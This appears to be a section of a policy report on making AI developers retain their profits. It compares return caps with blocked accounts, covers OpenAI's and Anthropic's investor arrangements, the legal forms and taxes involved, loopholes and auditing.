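In 2026, OpenAI agreed to a new cap on a different kind of payment, the revenue it shares with Microsoft. Reuters relayed a report that the total was limited to $38 billion, which could make OpenAI more attractive to other investors. A limit on one party's claim leaves more for everyone else, so investors don't object to caps as such.

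### A cap compared with a delay

The next table shows why the same investor might reject a cap but accept a holding period. It compares the effects of a $6 cap and a ten-year blocked account earning 4% on three possible payoffs from a stake, assuming the investor requires a 12% return.

| Payoff with no limit | With a $6 cap | With a ten-year blocked account, present value |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $2 | $0.95 |
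| $10 | $6 | $4.77 |
| $200 | $6 | $95 |

The cap takes nothing from investors' returns on a modest success and 97% of their returns on a spectacular one, while the delay takes about half the value of each. Investors who put money into OpenAI in 2024 were paying largely for the chance of a spectacular success, so they had much more reason to fight a cap than a delay. Such investors would therefore probably resist a retention rule less than this episode suggests. An investor who expects a small, steady profit would lose more from the delay.

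OpenAI's investors had already accepted the possibility of a long delay. The agreement for Aestas, LLC (2023), the company that held employees' interests in OpenAI, warns on its first page that OpenAI may never make a profit. It also lets OpenAI put any or all of its cash flow into research "without any obligation to the Members". OpenAI gave its outside investors a similar warning, and the Economist article *Smart money* reported that the board would decide when the reinvestment could end. These terms allowed free reinvestment with no fixed holding period, but they were not a retention rule because OpenAI could also choose to pay out.

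Microsoft invested $10 billion in January 2023 despite this, and the reports of the 2024 negotiations mention objections to the cap and the nonprofit's control, but not to the reinvestment clause. Part of the reason must be that OpenAI needed all its money anyway, so the clause didn't deprive investors of money they could otherwise have received. Investors could also hope to sell their stakes. The Information noted that OpenAI had already arranged large sales of existing stakes, which let people cash out without a dividend. Under the Aestas agreement, employees could not transfer their interests without the company's consent.

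Combining a fixed cap with a delay is much harsher than either alone, because the capped payout doesn't grow while investors wait. Suppose an investor requires a 12% annual return and has a 6-times cap. If they expect payment after ten years, they need a 52% chance of success to justify investing. If a rule then holds the money for five more years, they need a 91% chance. At the same required return, a fixed $60 billion paid ten years late is worth only $19 billion today. If the cap rises by 20% a year during the delay, the payment is worth about $120 billion today, twice as much as receiving $60 billion immediately. That may be why Microsoft's 2023 cap rose each year, although neither Microsoft nor OpenAI appears to have confirmed it. A drafter who wants both a cap and a holding period should let the cap rise by at least investors' required return while the money is held.

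### Anthropic's uncapped shares

Anthropic tried to protect its mission by restricting who controls the company, but it did not limit investors' returns. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. That duty is weak by itself because, as Not For Private Gain points out, only significant shareholders can enforce it under Delaware law, and none has done so in any reported case. Anthropic therefore added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake that can choose most of its directors.

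Anthropic, which had no cap on investors' returns, had raised $141.1 billion by the middle of 2026, according to Mint, before the sale of shares in its November listing. This doesn't prove that a cap would have prevented it from raising that much. Investors could also consider Anthropic's fast-growing revenue, and nobody can observe what they would have paid for capped shares.

Any large gift to the public from Anthropic's success depends mainly on its founders. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote that all of them had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. If the founders together owned 10% of the company (an invented figure), charities would eventually receive an 8% stake, less than a third of the OpenAI Foundation's. The pledge costs outside investors nothing, so it gives them no reason to prefer a rival. A retention rule would hardly affect it, because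 the founders could donate their shares directly or sell them and donate the proceeds.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares when it listed, even though it was unlikely to pay a dividend for years. They could sell the shares on any trading day, and they expected Anthropic to spend the money on becoming more valuable. Both attractions would remain under a law that required companies to reinvest their profits but let them choose how. If profits had to go into a blocked account, only the ability to sell would remain. Neither company's history shows what investors would pay for shares in a developer whose profits had to be held in government bonds.

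## Making the rule binding and closing the ways around it

OpenAI dropped its caps when new investors objected to them, and British companies' promises to restrain dividends lasted about three years. Companies could abandon a retention rule too unless somebody outside the company has both the power and a reason to enforce it. That reason is hard to supply because the people with a claim on retained profit are pleased to get it early, whereas a charity loses money it was expecting when a company fails to make a promised donation.

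### Contract, charter, licence or statute

A drafter can write the rule into a contract, the company's charter (its founding document), the conditions of a licence or a statute.

| Legal form | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party | Both parties together | The other party loses no money if the company breaks it |
| Charter | Shareholders | The board and shareholders | Shareholders gain from a breach |
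| Licence condition | The regulator | The regulator | It works only if the company needs the licence |
| Statute | A tax authority or regulator | The legislature | Companies can move abroad |

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Windfall Clause as a contract between the company and the body that would distribute its donations. That body could sue for any sum the company failed to pay. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal study its author shelved in 2023, doubts that this would work under English law. It expects that damages would fall short of the recipient's loss and that courts often could not order the company to carry out the contract. Damages would be even less adequate for enforcing a retention contract. If the company paid its shareholders $10 billion three years early, the other party would have lost nothing, so a court that compensates for losses would award almost nothing.

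The contract therefore needs to say what a company must pay if it breaks the rule. For example, a company that made an early distribution could owe the same amount to a named charity. The charity would then have a reason to watch the company and could sue for the money. Nobody appears to have proposed this. English courts won't enforce an agreed penalty that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects, so the contract should explain why early payouts matter. The England and Wales study recommends a long statement of purpose anyway, because English judges tend to read duties of good faith narrowly. It also recommends banning specific acts, such as giving another company rights to the AI in exchange for shares without a day's notice.

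Putting the rule in the company's charter gives more control over directors. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, lets directors declare dividends only within any restrictions in the charter, so a dividend that broke the rule would be unlawful. But the board and a majority of shareholders can usually amend a charter. An outside trust could prevent this by holding a special share with a veto over amendments. Companies should create that share early because in England, according to the study, it takes a 75% vote, which founders can often supply themselves before outside investors arrive.

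A regulator can enforce a licence condition without a lawsuit by threatening to suspend the licence. The European banks that cancelled dividends in 2020 were following a request with no legal force, probably because they would need their supervisor's goodwill later. But regulators can often waive the conditions they impose, and companies will press them to do so.

A statute is the best way to require a blocked account. It binds companies that would never sign an agreement, a tax authority can collect a missed deposit as it would an unpaid tax, and a legislature has to repeal it in public. If the legislature did repeal it, a matching restriction in a company's charter would remain.

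### Directors' freedom to keep profits

Shareholders who dislike a voluntary retention agreement could sue the directors who signed it. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that Delaware courts use the business judgment rule, deferring heavily to directors on how to spend the company's money. The courts treat dividends similarly, ordering a company to pay one only if the directors' refusal amounts to fraud or a gross abuse of discretion.

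Delaware courts also require corporate gifts to be reasonable, and use the 10% limit on tax deductions as a guide. Money the company keeps isn't a gift, so directors have more freedom to retain profits than to donate them. O'Keefe and colleagues' main defense of a huge donation is that it cost little when the directors promised it, because a windfall was so unlikely. But directors who sign the specimen rule when the company already earns $30 billion a year can't use that defense.

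Directors also need a business reason for retaining profits. In 1919 Michigan's highest court ordered the Ford Motor Company to pay a special dividend of about $19 million, after Henry Ford said he wanted to use the profits to employ more people and sell cheaper cars. Directors who agree to retain profits should therefore record what the company gains, such as a lower risk of harsher regulation. Directors of a public benefit corporation like Anthropic have more freedom, because they must also consider a public purpose. Courts defer less to directors who have a personal interest in the decision, and shareholders could argue that executives agreed because they wanted to control more money.

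### American taxes on keeping and paying out profit

The US *Internal Revenue Code* imposes a 20% accumulated earnings tax on companies that retain profits to help shareholders avoid income tax. Under *Sec. 533 Evidence of purpose to avoid income tax*, reproduced by Tax Notes, a company that keeps more than its business reasonably needs is presumed to have this purpose unless it proves otherwise.

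Under the Treasury regulation published by FindLaw, a company can justify keeping profit to expand, buy another business or repay business debts. Loans to shareholders and investments unrelated to the business count against it. A company saving for future needs must have "specific, definite, and feasible plans", according to the regulation as reproduced by the Bradford Tax Institute. A company that reinvests freely in data centres should pass this test easily, but a blocked account full of government bonds looks a lot like the hoarding that the tax targets.

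The accumulated earnings tax is most likely to fall on companies with few shareholders, according to The Florida Bar, but a ruling reproduced by CounselStack (1976) held that it can also apply to publicly held companies. For investors who require a 12% return, a five-year blocked account costs as much as a 31% tax on the deposit, and the accumulated earnings tax could raise that to about 51%. A company that makes deposits because a statute requires them has a good defence, since its purpose is to obey the law. The defence is weaker if the company volunteered, so a drafter who relies on voluntary agreement should ask Congress for an exemption.

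The *Internal Revenue Code* separately requires listed American companies to pay a tax of 1% of the value of the shares they buy back. On $10 billion of buybacks that is $100 million, which is too little to keep much money in a company. The tax is more useful as a model for drafting the rule, because it counts purchases by subsidiaries and partnerships that the company more than half owns and lets the Treasury add any transaction that is "economically similar" to a buyback.

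Two features of the buyback tax would create loopholes if copied into a retention rule. The tax leaves out unlisted companies, which in October 2026 included OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service's *The 1% Excise Tax on Stock Repurchases (Buybacks)* notes that any new shares a company issues, including shares for employees, reduce the taxable amount. A company that gave its staff $10 billion in shares and spent $10 billion buying shares from investors would owe no buyback tax, although $10 billion in cash had left the company.

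### Agreements between rivals

UK competition law bans companies from distorting trade through agreements with each other or looser "concerted practices". The England and Wales study says that even one company's public announcement can count as a concerted practice if it makes rivals less uncertain about what that company will do. The regulator can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and the agreement becomes void. A company that regretted signing might therefore accept the fine to get out of the agreement.

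According to the study, this is unlikely to happen to the Windfall Clause, which companies could have signed for other reasons, such as pleasing their employees. A blocked account is at greater risk. One of the study's more worrying cases is an AI race in which a company that signs has less to spend on research and so puts less pressure on its rivals. This would be a side effect of the Windfall Clause, but it is the purpose of a blocked account designed to slow AI development.

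The UK exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress, provided they give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and don't eliminate competition. The regulator has defined progress so narrowly that even improvements in public health don't count, so safer AI might not either. An agreement that allows free reinvestment has a better chance of exemption, because it leaves companies with more money for research.

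The study advises companies not to publicise their signatures or encourage rivals to sign. That would be difficult under an agreement that took effect only once companies responsible for 90% of capability spending had joined, because each company would need to know who else had signed. Companies could ask the UK regulator for a free, non-binding opinion in advance. A statute largely avoids the problem, because companies obeying a law haven't made an agreement with each other.

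### Nine ways around the rule

Most of the signs and remedies in this table are new suggestions.

| Way around the rule | Sign in the accounts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving profit to affiliates | Rising rents, fees or royalties paid to related companies | Cover the whole group and any company its main investors control |
| Selling the profitable assets | A large sale, or a business that disappears from the accounts | Count the gain as profit and bind the buyer |
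| Large salaries and share awards | Pay per employee jumps, or buybacks match share awards | Count buybacks in full and treat excessive pay to major shareholders as a distribution |
| Share sales arranged by the company | Loans or guarantees to the buyers | Allow the sales only if the company provides no money or guarantee |
| Loans secured on shares | Company loans to shareholders, or guarantees of their debts | Treat loans and guarantees from the company as distributions |
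| Overpriced purchases from investors | A price far above the value of the assets, followed by a write-down | Require an independent valuation and treat the excess as a distribution |
| Takeovers | The company repays or guarantees the buyer's debt | Bind the buyer and ban such payments |
| Spending before profit is counted | Costs jump, or revenue slips into the next year | Choose a profit measure that adds back research |
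| Moving abroad | Patents and models go to a foreign affiliate | Collect what the company owes before it leaves |

For donations, O'Keefe and colleagues consider two of these nine routes, moving profit to affiliates and selling profitable assets, and a simpler one that isn't in the table, paying dividends before the donation is due. They deal with affiliates by covering the whole group, as the specimen rule does, and this mostly works for retention too. But they also rely on fraudulent-transfer law, which protects creditors, and a retention rule doesn't normally create creditors. Covering the whole group also misses companies owned by the developer's investors rather than by the developer. If the investors own the company that rents chips to the developer, they can double the rent and take the profit that way.

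Their answer on early dividends doesn't work for a retention rule. A Delaware company normally pays dividends out of its surplus, which is roughly its assets minus its debts and a fixed amount of capital. Suppose the surplus is $100 billion. If the company owes a $50 billion donation, that debt reduces the surplus to $50 billion. If it has only promised to keep $50 billion, it has no such debt, so the surplus is still $100 billion and the directors could pay it all out. The English rule that distributions must come out of profits has the same gap. A retention rule therefore has to ban the payment itself.

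O'Keefe and colleagues argue that shareholders would gain nothing from selling assets at a fair price, because the Clause would take its share of the proceeds. The same is true of a retention rule if the sale price goes into the blocked account. But a business that would be worth $100 billion without the rule is worth only $48 billion to shareholders who require a 12% return if the rule locks up all its profits for ten years. If the company can split off the business and give them the shares, they own a $100 billion company that is free to pay dividends. Even a sale at $60 billion would benefit them if the buyer paid them directly. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on directors' duty to shareholders to prevent a cheap sale, but under a retention rule that duty would favour such a sale.

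Shareholders can also get their money early through a takeover. A buyer could borrow $60 billion to buy their shares and then have the company repay the loan out of its profits, so that the company in effect pays for its own purchase. A company can also distribute money by overpaying for something its investors own. If it pays them $10 billion for a start-up worth $4 billion, it has distributed $6 billion.

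If outside investors buy employees' shares, or a bank lends to a shareholder with her shares as security, no money leaves the company. A drafter should allow both because they make the wait easier for employees without weakening the rule. They become a problem when the company lends the buyer the money or guarantees the bank loan. The accumulated earnings rules published by the Internal Revenue Service (2004) already list signs for American tax officials to look for: loans to shareholders, spending for their personal benefit and assets unconnected with the business.

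If an American company moves abroad by reorganising under a new foreign parent, the buyback tax can still apply to the American company that remains. A retention rule could do the same, but it couldn't cover a developer that had always been foreign.

The specimen rule didn't define "distribution". To close most of these gaps, it should define the term to cover every dividend and buyback, and any other transfer of value to shareholders or people connected with them for which the group doesn't get equal value in return.

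### The incentive to look for loopholes

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that companies would try harder to escape the Windfall Clause as the sum at stake grew. If a company made $11 trillion in a year, he wrote, it would be rational to spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to get out of the Clause for that year alone. The drafters would have to write the Clause long before then, on a tiny budget. If they spent $10 million, the company could outspend them by a million to one.

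Leike found no legal battle in which one side outspent the other by anything close to a million to one. In the American tobacco settlement, the companies had to pay $206 billion over 25 years, and the states' legal fees exceeded $8 billion. At that ratio, the companies would have spent only about $8,000 on their defence. When McDonald's sued two campaigners for libel, it reportedly spent several million dollars and they spent about £30,000, a ratio of less than a thousand to one.

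Leike said his figures were made up, and the $10 trillion is too high. In a world economy of $110 trillion, the Clause's published rates would require a company with an $11 trillion profit to donate about $2 trillion. The company would have no reason to spend more than that to escape the Clause, but it could still outspend the drafters by 200,000 to one.

Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author of the 2020 report, replied that the Clause should have one recipient or only a few, so that each would have enough at stake to go to court. He also wanted the company to pay the legal fees of anyone enforcing the Clause, and to accept terms common in loan agreements, such as rules on its accounts and on where it is based. He thought the best option would be to turn the promised payments into a security. Other readers suggested that governments might also be much richer by then and could help with enforcement,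 and that spending more on lawyers stops helping at some point. The 2020 report adds that recipients could get access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in court.

The terms on legal fees and accounts would work for retention too. Lenders often limit dividends in loan agreements, so lawyers know how to draft limits of this kind. But a retention rule has no recipient who could sue to enforce it, unless the drafter creates one with something like the penalty payment to charity. Turning the promise into a security could also defeat a blocked account, because the company could sell claims on the account and get its cash back immediately.

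Companies also have less to gain by escaping a retention rule than by escaping a donation of the same size. A group that deposits $10 billion a year under the specimen rule has about $54 billion in the account after its fifth deposit. Releasing the full balance would be worth about $10 billion to shareholders who require a 12% return, and nothing to those who are content with 4%. Escaping a $54 billion donation would be worth up to the whole amount. However, a windfall may never happen, whereas a rule that starts at $10 billion of profit would give some companies a reason to look for loopholes right away.

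### Years of enforcement

A company must obey a retention rule for the whole holding period, whereas a donation is complete once the charity has the money. If the company has a 5% chance each year of finding a way out of the rule, it has a 23% chance of escaping within five years and a 40% chance within ten. New managers may also feel less bound by a promise they didn't make.

Mistakes are also harder to undo. O'Keefe and colleagues expect courts to protect a charity's right to a promised donation, because judges are reluctant to harm innocent third parties. If a company pays a dividend too early, the innocent third parties are the shareholders who received it, and a court may be reluctant to make millions of them pay it back.

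An outside trustee can prevent this by holding the money. A blocked account held by a trustee is probably easier to enforce than a donation of the same size, because shareholders still own the money and the company can't spend it. Disputes would mostly be about how much to deposit. Under free reinvestment the company holds the money, but managers usually like having it, so the pressure to break the rule would come mainly from shareholders. Restricted reinvestment is the hardest to enforce because the company holds the money and an outsider has to judge every use of it for years.

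### What an auditor needs

An auditor would need these documents every year:

- accounts for the whole group and for companies that its main investors control
- a calculation showing how the group got from its published profit to its deposit
- the trustee's statement of the blocked account
- a list of all payments, loans and guarantees to major shareholders, directors and people connected with them
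- records of share awards, buybacks and any share sales the company arranged
- independent valuations of assets bought from investors, sold or split off
- loan agreements, including any that mention the blocked account
- the board's plans for retained profit, which would also help the company defend itself against the accumulated earnings tax

Any of these results would suggest that the rule is failing:

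- Revenue grows quickly for several years while deposits stay flat or fall.
- A growing share of the business's profit goes to companies outside the rule.
- The group's borrowing rises by about as much as the blocked account, which means that external capital is replacing the locked money.
- The group writes down businesses soon after buying them from its own investors.
- Shareholders receive more cash from the group than its reported distributions can explain.
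- The regulator grants most requests for early release.
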